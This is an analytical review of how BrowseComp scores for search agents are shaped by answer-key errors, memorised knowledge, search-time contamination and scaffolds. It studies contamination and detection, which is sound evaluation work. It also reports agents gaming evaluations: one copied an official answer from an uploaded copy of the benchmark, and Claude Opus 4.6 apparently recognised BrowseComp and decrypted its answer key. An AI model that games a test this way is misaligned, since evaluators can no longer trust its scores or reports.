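The best evidence about the answer key comes from Zhao and colleagues, who built a system for checking answers. It breaks a question into separate requirements, searches for evidence on each one, and labels the requirement as supported, contradicted or not found. A candidate answer's score is the share of requirements labeled as supported. People who reviewed 266 of these labels agreed with about 96% of them.

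Zhao and colleagues then used the system to look for errors in 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp that replaces the live web with a fixed corpus of documents. People reviewed the questions that the system flagged as suspicious and confirmed errors in 10 of the 200.

If all ten errors would make a correct agent lose a mark, the ceiling is 95%. With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3% to 9%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 91% to 97%. But the ten errors are of two kinds that affect scores differently.

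In the first kind of error, the question contains a false clue. One question says that the author of an article about an animated film won an architecture medal, but the medal winner is a different person with the same name. Zhao and colleagues looked for this kind of error among questions where the model had given the reference answer anyway. A false clue wastes an agent's time and may lead it to reject the right film, but the agent can still earn the mark.

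In the second kind, several answers are correct but the answer key accepts only one. For example, one question asks for an esports player's previous team. The player had been on several, so Zhao and colleagues revised the key to accept any of three. Under the original key, an agent that picked one of the three at random would be marked correct a third of the time.

The true ceiling may therefore be above 95%. But the audit could easily miss the most damaging errors. If the reference answer is wrong, a good agent will never produce it, so the search for false clues won't find the question. The search for multiple answers won't find it either unless the wrong answer passes every check. BrowseComp-Plus may also be cleaner than the original BrowseComp, since people had already verified its documents.

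Chen and colleagues found further problems in the original BrowseComp while grading their own agent. They list eight entries, most of which are harmless if an LLM judge follows tolerant rules and accepts the correct forms. For example, two reference answers misspell a person's name, and another differs from the correct title only in its quotation marks.

Only one of the eight questions clearly has two different answers. It asks for an actor who fits five clues about dates of birth and marriage, children, and a school founded in the 1940s. The answer key lists Rishi Kapoor, but Matthew Modine also fits, because he attended an acting studio founded in 1949 and the question doesn't specify the type of school. Such oversights are likely when question writers work backwards from an answer. Chen and colleagues came across the eight cases while grading and did not audit all 1,266 questions, so eight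 is a minimum and not an error rate.

Mistakes by the grader probably add little. In Zhao and colleagues' check of 200 graded answers, people disagreed with the LLM judge once.

Mythos 5 matched the answer key on 93.3% of the questions in a multi-agent setup, so the ceiling is unlikely to be much lower than that, unless the agents remembered some of the answers or found them leaked online. Given this score and the audit, the most plausible ceiling is about 95% to 97%. GPT-6 Astra could then gain roughly 3.5 to 5.5 more points, which is about half of what it misses. The other half would reflect errors in the benchmark.

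A ceiling in this range would also explain why progress seems to have slowed. Measured against 100%, the error rate halved about every six months between April 2025 and April 2026, then fell at a rate that would halve it in about ten months. If 5% of the questions are unwinnable, the avoidable errors fell from 43.5% to 7.1% and then to 3.5%, halving about every five months throughout. This calculation uses only three scores from different set-ups, so it shows only that a flattening curve need not mean that agents have stopped improving.

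### Training on questions of the same form

A hard benchmark can saturate quickly partly because its question format is easy to copy. Chen and colleagues' agent, Bathys, is a well-documented example. It comes in two sizes, 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), both small by current standards.

Chen and colleagues generate questions like the one about the film with three actors, then screen them for difficulty. An agent that sees only the question attempts it repeatedly, and the question passes if the agent's success rate is below a set threshold. If the question is too easy or has a second answer, the software rewrites the clues and tests it again, up to a limit. This automates the checks that BrowseComp's writers did by hand.

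In the first of three training stages, teacher models work through the questions, and filters discard attempts with faulty tool use, pointless repeated searches or answers that the evidence doesn't support. Bathys then learns to imitate the remaining attempts, including their search queries and final answers.

The second stage, preference training, uses 10,672 attempts that Chen and colleagues assembled, half labelled good and half bad. Bad attempts include those that settle early on a candidate that fits only some of the clues and those that keep searching after finding enough evidence. Training makes the model more likely to produce the good attempts, and less likely to produce the bad ones, than it was at the start of the stage.

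The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Bathys tries each question eight times, and training strengthens the steps in attempts that do better than the average of the eight. Long searches cause a complication here. When an attempt fills the model's context, the software compresses the earlier history, which splits the attempt into segments. If every segment had equal weight, attempts with more segments would influence the model more. Chen and colleagues correct for this by scaling each segment's training signal:

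A_k = (L_k / L) × A

Here A is the signal for the whole attempt, L is the amount of text the model wrote in it, and L_k is the amount in segment k. A segment with a quarter of the text gets a quarter of the weight.

On a fixed sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, the larger Bathys model scored 65.0% after the first stage of training, 66.5% after the second and 75.5% after the third. The second stage's gain is only three questions, so it could easily be chance. On the full benchmark, the final model scored 80.49%, compared with 51.97% for Qwen3.6-27B, the open model that Chen and colleagues started from. Training doesn't explain the whole increase, because on the full benchmark Bathys also reviewed each completed search and tried again if the evidence looked weak.

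Even so, the improvement is large for a model of this size. In November 2025, MiroThinker, another family of trained search agents, had a best score of 47.1% in Wizwand's list, from a model with 72 billion parameters. A year later, Bathys was within three points of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 83.4%, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about sixty times as many parameters.

BrowseComp alone would suggest that the two models are nearly equal at search, but they differ more on the other benchmarks that Chen and colleagues report. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads by 7.3 points on BrowseComp-ZH and by 15 points on xbench-DeepSearch. Bathys leads by 4.5 points on Seal-0, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Xbench-DeepSearch and Seal-0 have only about a hundred questions each, so a lead of a few points means little, but the 15-point lead is probably real.

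Training on generated questions seems to teach some skills that carry over to other tests. The third stage raised Bathys's score on Seal-0 by 12.6 points and on xbench-DeepSearch by 8. Bathys also came first in one week of FutureX, a live forecasting test, although that week had only 46 events and forecasting depends on more than search. But the third stage lowered its score on BrowseComp-ZH by 3.8 points, even though that benchmark uses the same kind of question in Chinese.

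Chen and colleagues also tried a standard form of reinforcement learning in the third stage, without their handling of compressed searches. The resulting model scored 66.0% on the BrowseComp sample, almost the same as before this training, but its accuracy fell by 10 points on both BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch and by 6 points on Seal-0. An evaluator using only BrowseComp would have missed these declines.

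## Do high-scoring agents find answers or already know them?

A BrowseComp score may also depend on what a model learned before the test. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this with three experiments on existing benchmarks, then introduces a new benchmark built from recent facts. The paper argues that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the web mainly to confirm it, which it calls intrinsic knowledge dependence.

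### Answering without tools

In the first experiment, the team took away all tools and told six models to answer from memory. Each model tried each question four times, and the team reported pass@4, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once. On BrowseComp, pass@4 ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0% on BrowseComp-ZH.

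Pass@4 makes a model's memory look more dependable than it is. A model with a pass@4 of 44.5% could have a single-try accuracy anywhere from 11% (if it got each of those questions right only once in four tries) to 44.5% (if it got them right every time). The instructions also required a best guess when the model was unsure. But even 11% is far above the 0.6% that OpenAI measured for GPT-4o without browsing in 2025.

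With tools, MiniMax M2.5's score rose 28.5 points to 73.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose 49.4 points to 69.8%. DeepSeek gained more from searching, despite its lower final score. If both models still correctly answer the questions they could answer without tools, searching let MiniMax answer about 51% of the remaining questions and DeepSeek about 62%.

### Knowing the facts without having seen the test

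Developers usually look for memorised test items by checking whether the benchmark's text appears in the training data. But a model can answer a question that was not in its training data if it learned the relevant facts in training. For the film question described earlier, a model that has learned the casts of enough films with Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine can name *The Dark Knight Rises* without searching, and a check for copied text would not detect this.

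General knowledge also helps models guess answers. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) asked models without internet access which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock in September 2025. Many leading models correctly guessed the CIA, because it has a long history of covert operations abroad.

Closed-book accuracy (accuracy without any tools) can't distinguish these routes from plain memorisation. Some BrowseComp answers have leaked onto the public web, so a few of the models' correct answers may come from there. The remedy depends on the source of the answers, because keeping a test secret prevents leaks but doesn't stop models from learning the facts behind the questions.

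This is why a fixed set of questions gradually turns into a test of knowledge. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and finds a share s of the others by searching. Its score is then

k + (1 − k)s

If s stays at 50% while k rises from 20% to 45%, the score climbs from 60% to 72.5% with no improvement in search.

Several results fit this account. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small language models of three sizes on Natural Questions, with and without a passage containing the answer. The larger models knew more, so the passage helped them less, multiplying accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest model and by 1.9 for the largest. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models can recall a wider range of facts when they reason before answering, so k can rise even without new training data.

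Questions about changing facts can also become answerable from memory if their wording stays the same. FreshQA is a fixed set of questions whose answers change over time. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, correctly answered 74.3% of them and 46.8% of those with fast-changing answers. Many of the answers change slowly or predictably enough for a model to get them right without searching.

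### Searching when the evidence is missing

The second experiment used BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed corpus. Labels show which documents support each answer, which are irrelevant, and which are "hard negatives" that look relevant but don't help. LiveBrowseComp deleted the supporting documents and had six agents search the rest.

All six agents did worse with unhelpful search results than with no search. Average pass@4 fell from 26.1% closed-book to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell 36.5 points to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6 scored 2.3%, less than a tenth of its closed-book result. The team argues that a robust agent would ignore unhelpful results and keep its plausible answer, and that these agents use search to confirm their guesses.

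Misleading documents could explain some of this, because the hard negatives stayed in the corpus and may have drawn agents towards wrong candidates. Running the same test with only irrelevant documents, or with a search tool that returns nothing, would measure the size of this effect.

The instructions may matter just as much. The closed-book prompt required models to commit to a best guess, whereas the default search prompt required them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the search prompt has good reason to withhold an answer it can't support, but the benchmark scores that as a failure. Many users would prefer an agent that admits it found no evidence. A fairer comparison would instruct both groups to guess.

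The result also counts against the strongest version of the team's claim, that agents answer from memory and search only as a formality. If that were true, deleting documents would have left their scores near 26%. The scores did not stay there, so search results do change what agents answer, even when those results are useless.

### Where the search queries come from

In the third experiment, the team traced where the key information in each query first appeared. More than half of all queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds. The team also measured how much of the supporting evidence agents used after retrieving it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The four agents in this analysis used between 24.7% and 32.2%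 of the supporting evidence they retrieved.

The low rate of use in the second figure may partly reflect repetition, since an agent has little reason to mention the same facts each time they come up. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus and found that once an agent had retrieved a document containing enough to derive the answer, 58% to 74% of its later searches added no new evidence.

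Agents that find the right document usually use it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, there were 366 questions on which some agents retrieved a document containing the answer and others did not. The agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2% of the time.

Liu and colleagues take the 2.2% as a sign that agents almost never answer from memory. Yet three of their six models, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had closed-book pass@4 scores of 22% to 26% on the same benchmark. Both findings can hold if a model that already knows the answer searches for it by name, because it will then probably retrieve the right document and be counted as having found the evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate skill at writing queries from knowledge that informs the queries.

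### A benchmark built from recent facts

To reduce the role of memory, LiveBrowseComp draws on six databases that record new events as they happen, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. It keeps only events from the previous 90 days and excludes famous ones, because later training can teach models about major news within days. For news, these filters cut about 459,000 articles to about 1,000. LiveBrowseComp also excludes facts that might still change, such as a film's box-office takings.

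Annotators then wrote questions with at least one clue that depends on a recent fact. One question asks for the title of an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. The only clue to one of its production companies is a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero.

Reviewers checked each answer and looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones. If they found a substitute for every recent page, they discarded the question. Three other annotators tried to solve each question, and the team removed any that one of them solved within half an hour. The final set has 335 questions.

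Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the eleven models' mean accuracy over four tries (avg@4) ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the scores it lists imply drops of 14 to 36.

A separate group of annotators found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions they tried and 30% of the BrowseComp ones. The team therefore attributes the models' drop to the loss of their knowledge advantage. The similar rates support this explanation, but small samples could hide a real difference. With 100 questions from each benchmark, for example, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points.

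These results describe models available in spring 2026. Models trained since then may have learned some of the facts.

### How much of the drop does knowledge explain?

The closed-book scores allow a rough check. Suppose a model knows a share k of BrowseComp's answers and always gets those questions right when it can search. If its BrowseComp score is b, its accuracy on the remaining questions is

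(b − k)/(1 − k)

This is a minimum, because a model that misses some questions whose answers it knew must do better on the others to reach the same score. The table's estimate of k is closed-book pass@4 on BrowseComp-Plus, which contains 830 of BrowseComp's questions.

| Model | Closed-book pass@4 | BrowseComp score | Minimum on questions it didn't know | LiveBrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
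| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 58% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 51% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 50% | 38.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 50% | 31.7% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 48% | 28.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 29% | 28.0% |

For MiniMax M2.5, answers it already knew could explain almost all of the drop. For the other five models, a gap of 12 to 24 points remains even on BrowseComp questions that they couldn't answer from memory. Partial knowledge may account for some of this gap, because a model that can't name the answer may still recognise a few clues and write better queries.

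Poor search coverage is another possible explanation. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) points out that a question is guaranteed to need search only if the fact is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results. LiveBrowseComp's filters mainly address the first condition. A page about a new eight-minute documentary may rank low in a search engine or be missing from its index, and the team acknowledges using only one search service. The human results make it unlikely that most of the pages are unfindable, but people may have used better search tools or opened pages that the agents' software couldn't read.

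The choice of search service seems to matter for recent facts. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026) compared several services on FreshQA, and all five models were most accurate with their own built-in search. The LiveBrowseComp annotators recorded every page they visited, so researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the agents' search tool returns those pages and whether their page reader can open them.

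Recency alone does not make questions hard for agents. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write questions about major news events from late 2025, and a person checked them and approved 200. Several models answered 82% to 85% of these with at most five searches. Without internet access, leading models answered 10% to 21.5%. The press covered these events widely and the questions probably needed fewer steps than LiveBrowseComp's, so the difficulty of LiveBrowseComp must come from something besides recency, such as obscurity or longer chains of clues.

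Scores show a similar drop on a second benchmark of recent facts. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 800 questions whose answers depend on facts from 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 46.2% of the English questions with tools and 9.0% without them. Three other models scored 23 to 28 points below their published BrowseComp results.

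But Wang and colleagues limited searching to 40 tool calls per question, which caused some of that drop. At its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit less often and scored 34.5%. Their questions also contain errors, since only 87.8% of a sample passed all three quality checks.

LiveBrowseComp allowed more steps, up to 250, but it capped how much text agents could keep in context and did not let them summarise earlier searches to save space. On BrowseComp, agents solved a cluster of questions within a few turns. That cluster largely disappeared on LiveBrowseComp, which the team interprets as a sign of real exploration. However, longer searches also fill an agent's context more often, which could lower scores regardless of what the agent knows.

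### Can eleven models show that the rankings change?

The LiveBrowseComp paper also claims that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance. Its evidence is a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. BrowseComp's correlation was 0.87 with BrowseComp-ZH and 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp.

Eleven models are too few to establish that difference. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.57 to 0.97 for the first correlation and 0.25 to 0.93 for the second. Many of the LiveBrowseComp scores are also close together. The top four are within 3.2 points of each other, and the standard error of a score near 40% on 335 questions can be as large as 2.7 points.

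Much of the apparent change comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which ranks last of the eleven on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The scores listed in the paper give a correlation of 0.77 between the two benchmarks, slightly higher than the reported 0.74. Without DeepSeek v3.2, this correlation rises to 0.92, while the correlation between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH is 0.86. For the other ten models, BrowseComp therefore predicts the order on LiveBrowseComp at least as well as the order on BrowseComp-ZH.

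DeepSeek v3.2's rise may not be stable either. It beat GLM 5.0 by 9 points on LiveBrowseComp, but on EvoBrowseComp it trailed GLM 5.0 by 16 points in English and tied with it in Chinese. The cap on tool calls could have contributed to that reversal.

DeepSeek v3.2's BrowseComp score is also in some doubt. The LiveBrowseComp paper lists 51.4% for the model on BrowseComp and 65.0% on BrowseComp-ZH, the same published figures that Wang and colleagues quote. If the team took these from a developer's report without rerunning the tests, a change of scaffold could explain part of the model's move up the ranking. The general fall in scores is much better supported than the claim about rankings, because all eleven models scored lower on LiveBrowseComp.

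### Is it wrong to guess first and check afterwards?

Skilled researchers also start from guesses, and guessing well is arguably part of being good at research. A film historian faced with the three-actor question, for example, would think of likely films and check their casts.

Guesses can also lead an agent to evidence it would otherwise miss. *AgentIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent looking for a musician whose work belongs to a subgenre with a "euphoric finale". The agent guessed that this meant progressive house. It also narrowed the musician's country, which joined the EU in 1995, to Sweden, Finland or Austria. Both guesses were right and made the search much smaller. The LiveBrowseComp analysis would probably class a query built on them as coming from the model, even though the query helped the agent discover something new.

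Searching for facts that a model has already learned wastes time and money. *AdaSearch* (2025) calls this fault tool overuse. It found that Search-R1, an agent trained to search, ran a search for every question, including ones it could have answered from memory.

This defence holds when the agent tests its guess against the evidence and drops it if the evidence contradicts it. In one question that Liu and colleagues examined, the solver has to identify a US state from clues about its capital, population growth and borders, then name its state bird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away the clues that didn't fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 went through candidate states one by one and correctly arrived at Idaho and the mountain bluebird.

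Settling early on a candidate can also work well. On another question, GLM 5.1 identified the author of an article within 19 rounds of searching, while Kimi K2.6 kept trying new ideas for 90 rounds and failed. Across all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and the reverse happened on 68. BrowseComp scores don't show which guesses an agent checked.

The defence also depends on how people use the score. If a buyer wants correct answers to questions about well-documented subjects, it makes little difference whether they come from memory or from search, as long as the agent checks them. But a buyer who wants an agent to work with last week's filings or a company's private files needs evidence that it can find things it doesn't already know. A BrowseComp score probably overstates how well an agent can do this.

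Telling a model not to use its knowledge is a poor solution. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with a prompt that forbids any knowledge beyond basic common sense. An instruction can't remove what a model has learned, which may still influence the queries it writes. If the instruction worked, it would also rule out useful guesses like progressive house.

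## How often do agents find the benchmark's own answers online?

If someone has posted a benchmark's questions and answers online, an agent can come across them during the test and copy an answer it doesn't know, without doing the search that the benchmark is supposed to test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem search-time contamination in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, and define it as retrieving clues to an answer from material derived from the test itself.

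Search benchmarks test agents on finding answers on the web, so whether an answer counts as leaked depends on where the page came from. An agent asked for Idaho's state bird has done the task if it finds the answer in an encyclopaedia, but not if it finds it in a copy of the answer key.

Contamination of training data happens before the test, when a model learns from text that includes the benchmark. Search-time contamination requires a working search tool, and it can affect a model that finished training before the benchmark existed. It can also vary between runs as search results change. But it is easier to study than training contamination, because the agent's log shows which pages it opened, and evaluators can block a page and repeat the question. Evaluators cannot detect the problem from the final score alone, which is one reason Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis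 is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, want them to examine logs routinely.

### The first measurements

In May and June 2025, Han and colleagues ran three of Perplexity's search agents on three question sets. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual ones. The team checked each log for URLs containing the benchmark's name on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

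Each agent retrieved a page containing the benchmark's answers for about 3.4% of HLE questions. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, then found the official answer in a copy of the benchmark that a third party had uploaded, and submitted that instead.

On HLE, one agent was over 10 points more accurate on the affected questions than on the others, and another was 20 points more accurate. Those questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. This is stronger evidence because it compares results on the same questions. It may understate the effect, since the agents could have found copies on other sites.

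Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, give a general way to measure such effects. A leak inflates a score only if the agent finds it, uses it, and gets credit that it would not otherwise have earned. They define the gap as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it. If leaks affect a share c of the questions, they raise the overall score by c × G. If the 15% drop on HLE means 15 percentage points, the leaks added about 0.034 × 15, or half a point.

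The address check is crude. It flags any Hugging Face address containing "hle", which would include a dataset about athletes, and the published code would miss an address with "HLE" in capitals. It also ignores every other website. To look for wider leaks, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, and scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. The limit may have lowered scores by removing later copies of the questions or by removing ordinary pages published since the release.

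Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages. Han and colleagues suspect that these agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If so, the rate may rise if later tools can read them.

### Three levels of leakage

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the EvoBrowseComp team) looked for leaks beyond Hugging Face and classified them by severity. The mildest level is benchmark metadata leakage, in which the search results include a web address that seems to point to the benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. The detector compares each address with a list of patterns.

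In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or its source passage, but not the answer. The detector finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.

Explicit answer leakage is the most serious level, because the page contains both the question and the correct answer. An LLM judge checks for both, and the wording must match the benchmark question over long passages, so a practice question about a similar patient of a different age doesn't count.

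The team checked only the explicit-answer detector against human judgment. Reviewers confirmed 37 of the 39 leaks it flagged on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. On part of Medbullets, another set of exam questions, the detector flagged no false leaks and caught 83% of the real ones, but the counts imply that there were at most a dozen real leaks.

The metadata detector probably flags too many pages. Its patterns include all of GitHub and any address containing the word "test", so a page about blood tests could count as a leak. It can also miss exam sites that aren't on its list.

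In its main experiment, the team ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. The table lists each question under the most serious level of leakage found.

| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address only | Question context, no answer | Explicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 351 | 16 | 34 (2.7%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 114 | 6 | 42 (7.7%) |
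| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 934 | 115 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 971 | 0 | 23 (0.9%) |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 66 | 3 | 3 (2.0%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 81 | 5 | 9 (3.0%) |

MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, accounts for 507 of the 618 explicit leaks. Many exam-preparation sites and forums reproduce its questions. This copying matters more than the benchmark's age, because MedQA is older and leaked far less. The agent also took about 16 steps per question on MedMCQA and fewer than 7 on MedQA, so it had more chances to come across a copy of a MedMCQA question.

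Leaked answers changed the agent's behavior. On MedMCQA, its working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found an explicit answer and 79% of the time just after. The 19% figure is misleadingly low because the team counted any step without a stated answer as wrong. The agent scored 72% on this benchmark with no search at all.

### Are the contaminated questions equally hard?

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The agent scored 24.8% on the whole set and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of a leak, a difference of 4 points.

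This comparison assumes that the clean questions are as hard as the contaminated ones, which is doubtful. Hard questions take more searches, and each search is another chance to bring up a suspicious address, so hard questions are more likely to be counted as contaminated. This bias hides score inflation. On the other hand, widely copied questions may cover popular topics that ordinary web pages also explain well, which would make the inflation look larger than it is.

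Other results from the same experiment show that the groups of questions differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 90.2% on the clean questions and 87.3% overall, so the method behind the 4% figure would imply that leaks lowered its score. It got only 62% right on the 115 questions whose context it found without an answer. Seeing a question's wording is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so these questions were probably harder.

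HLE-149 is also too small to support the 4% figure. Only three of its questions had explicit leaks, which could have raised the agent's score by at most 2 points. The agent scored 8.4 points higher on questions with any sign of a leak than on those with none, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 22 points.

MedMCQA allows a better estimate. The agent got about 95% of the explicitly leaked questions right and about 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, G is 10 points and the leaks added roughly 2.5 points (0.24 × 10). This estimate still assumes equal difficulty, but it uses far more questions and counts only leaks that revealed the answer. Rerunning the 507 questions with the leaking pages blocked would avoid the assumption.

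### Do medical exams resemble browsing benchmarks?

These leak rates may not apply to browsing benchmarks. Many sites publish medical exam questions with answers because students want them, but few people outside AI research have a reason to copy BrowseComp.

Gemini Deep Research opened a page with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks could add almost nothing. Models know much more of the material in medical exams than in BrowseComp, where agents depend more on search and a leaked answer could make a bigger difference to each affected question.

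The middle level of leakage, finding a question's source article, doesn't fit browsing benchmarks such as BrowseComp, where finding the source is the task. Wang and colleagues count it as contamination because a medical exam is supposed to test reasoning. PubMedQA, whose questions come from research abstracts, falls in between. Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources, had no leaks on MedQA, but its leak rate on PubMedQA was 65% or 78% (the paper gives both figures). Some of those cases may just be good literature searches.

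Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They used a language model to search agents' logs for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer in a copy of the dataset or in a research paper. They checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which tests for false alarms but not for missed cases.

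### Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp

Han and colleagues recommended BrowseComp as a better test of search agents than HLE, but agents can obtain its answers too. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, reports that the model recognised the test and then obtained its answers, rather than coming across a copy in ordinary search results. Such cases could become more common as agents improve, even if nobody posts new copies.

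Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model gives the size of the effect. Anthropic made the single-agent correction mentioned earlier after running an improved system for detecting such cases over its BrowseComp logs in March 2026. The same check also lowered the score of a team in which a lead agent assigns the research to others.

| Setup | Cases flagged | Share of 1,266 questions | Original score | Corrected score |
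|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 3 | 0.24% | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Multi-agent | 11 | 0.87% | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Both scores fell by three questions. Anthropic marked the three single-agent answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For the multi-agent setup, it blocked the leaks and reran all 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. G for these questions was about 27 points, which makes the correction 0.0087 × 27, or 0.24 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the multi-agent score would have dropped to 85.9%.

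Multi-agent systems may find more leaked answers because they run more searches. The difference between 11 multi-agent cases and 3 single-agent cases is weak evidence for this. It could be due to chance, and the single-agent count excludes any cases that Anthropic's earlier checks had caught.

A quarter of a point is much smaller than the gains on BrowseComp since then, so leaks on this scale can't explain the rise in scores, though they could reorder the closely matched leaders. The correction comes from a developer that looked for leaks and removed them, and one that didn't could report a higher score for an equally good agent.

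Shortcuts are much more common on some other benchmarks. Shao and colleagues found evidence of them in 67% of the logs they examined from OpenAI's Frontier Science benchmark. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, the difference ranged from 45 to 100 points.

### Blocklists, log reviews and closed environments

A blocklist stops an agent from opening known sources of leaks. The blocklist Anthropic used for HLE covers all of Hugging Face, several homework-help sites, and individual papers, blog posts and forum threads. Its length shows how widely the questions have spread. Because a blocklist matches addresses, it can't block copies on unlisted sites. Blocking whole sites also removes legitimate sources. For example, an agent that couldn't open Hugging Face would fail the VERITAS task of finding a particular model there.

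Benchmark makers can restrict downloads or add a canary string, a distinctive text that helps developers keep a dataset out of training data. Neither did much to prevent the leaks that Han and colleagues found. HLE and GPQA restrict access, but other people had uploaded unrestricted copies, some with the canary string removed.

Reviewing logs can catch leaks that a blocklist misses. Anthropic had a language model read every HLE log from runs with search, and people checked the logs it flagged. This first review missed three cases, and correcting for them lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested similar detectors on coding, research and customer-service benchmarks. The detectors found real problems that people would probably have overlooked but missed others, and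 their accuracy varied with the benchmark and the model doing the checking.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, warns in its guidance on reviewing logs that reading a small sample is not enough when leaks are rare. If a share r of logs contain a leak and a reviewer notices a share s of those, the chance of finding none in n logs is (1 − rs)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/(rs). Mohl and colleagues assume that a person notices 80% of problems, so finding no leaks in 75 logs is enough to rule out a leak rate of 5%. Ruling out the 0.24% rate from the single-agent BrowseComp run would take about 1,600 logs, more than the number of questions in the benchmark.

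Publishing the logs would let outsiders check them too. Wang and colleagues recommend this, but Han and colleagues point out that published logs can spread the questions and answers further. Sharing the logs only with auditors would reduce that risk.

An isolated environment such as BrowseComp-Plus offers the strongest protection, because the agent can search only a fixed corpus. But someone still has to check the corpus for copies of the test, and the agent may remember answers from training. The scaffold can also leak answers, even when the agent has no web access. Kapoor and colleagues found that an official agent for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had real test items among the worked examples in its instructions.

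## How much of a score comes from the search engine, the scaffold and the budget?

A fixed corpus also lets evaluators change one part of an agent's setup at a time. This is useful because a BrowseComp score depends on the model, the search engine, the software that opens pages, how the scaffold manages context, the number of agents and attempts, and the limits on searching. Many of these can change a score by more than 3.5 points, the spread among the five best published results.

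### Building BrowseComp-Plus

*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, aims to separate the search engine's contribution from the model's. This is difficult with commercial search services because they don't disclose how they rank pages, and both the rankings and the web change over time. The figures here come from the 2026 version of the paper.

To find documents supporting each answer, the team first gave OpenAI's o3 model each of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with its answer, and asked it to find a web page supporting each clue. The model failed on 124 questions, and the team dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every page it cited. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours on the remaining 1,005, marking the passage that justified each clue and searching for replacements where the evidence fell short. They could fully support 830 questions.

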